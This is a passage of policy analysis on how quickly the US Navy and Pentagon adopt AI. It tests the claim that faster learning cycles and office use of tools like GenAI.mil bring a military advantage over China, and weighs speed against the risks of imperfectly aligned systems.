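Plumb and Horowitz (2025), in *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, provide the best outside support for the claim about rivals. Both are former Pentagon officials, and Radha Plumb ran the CDAO. They argue that adoption will decide whether the American or the Chinese military wins the AI race, because impressive trials give neither an advantage unless the technology spreads. Their best example is a program to link information across military operations centers. The program had a basic working version in 18 months and spread around the world within another six, which they credit to changing the work along with the technology. The example is a good one, although they had a reason to stress adoption because they were also protesting the demotion of Plumb's old office.

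That example isn't about paperwork, though, and neither is the experience behind the Navy's July strategy. Cao wrote in its foreword that naval forces had defeated hundreds of drones and missiles from Iran and its proxies this year and were learning unusually fast. Speed clearly matters when one ship has worked out how to stop a new kind of drone and other ships need to know how.

The strategy's authors argue that in a long war with many "learning cycles", the side that adapts faster will dominate. The logic is that of compound interest. Suppose two navies each become 2% more effective every time they complete a cycle of trying something, learning from it and changing what they do. One takes a month per cycle and the other three months. After a year:

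- faster navy: 1.02^12 ≈ 1.27
- slower navy: 1.02^4 ≈ 1.08

The faster navy is about 17% ahead if it learns as much from each hurried cycle as its rival learns from each slow one. But if it skips the checking and gains only 0.5% per cycle, it ends the year at 1.06, behind its rival. In the challenge, people learn very little from a cycle if they record the time saved but never find out whether the work was any good.

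Paperwork can still affect fighting strength indirectly. The clearest case is work that a ship is waiting for, such as a purchase order for a part it needs to sail. Plumb and Horowitz say AI can cut the time to produce a contract from weeks to hours, and if the contract was holding up the part, the ship sails sooner. Babick expects crews to use the hours saved on logs for training, rest or tactical planning, all of which make them better in combat. Practice with AI may help as well, since a sailor who has caught Gemini misreading a supply instruction might be quicker to question an AI system's advice about a failing engine. That idea is reasonable, but nobody seems to have tested it.

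Most of the time savings in the challenge probably have a weaker connection than these. Michael himself said of GenAI.mil in June that "we're talking about the average employee", not the warfighters in Central Command. Faster award nominations are welcome, but they seem unlikely to help the US Navy compete with China's.

The January strategy doesn't fill this gap. Hegseth wrote that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future, that "speed wins", and that the Pentagon must treat cycle time and adoption rates as "decisive variables". He listed GenAI.mil under "Enterprise", apart from the warfighting and intelligence projects, and didn't explain how office use would lead to an advantage in battle. He also gave no figure for how quickly China's military is adopting AI. Plumb and Horowitz describe Chinese adoption as accelerating, but they don't give a figure either. The public has no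 measurement of either side with which to judge the memo's aim of learning "faster than the competition".

Hegseth's main defense of speed is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", a line the Navy repeated in July. He didn't define alignment, which in AI usually means that a system does what people intend. The claim may be true for some uses and false for others. If the Navy starts using AI for travel forms a month late, it loses a little staff time, and if the AI gets a form wrong, someone corrects it. For a system that advises a captain on incoming missiles, a month's delay and an undetected fault could each lead to deaths, so the Navy has to compare the two risks for that system. Navy and Marine Corps leaders took roughly this view at a 2026 conference in San Diego, where MeriTalk reported that they described adoption as a balance of risk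 and reward.

Staff reluctance had little to do with the wait of more than six months for ChatGPT. Sailors could not have shortened that wait by entering time savings in the Navy's portal.
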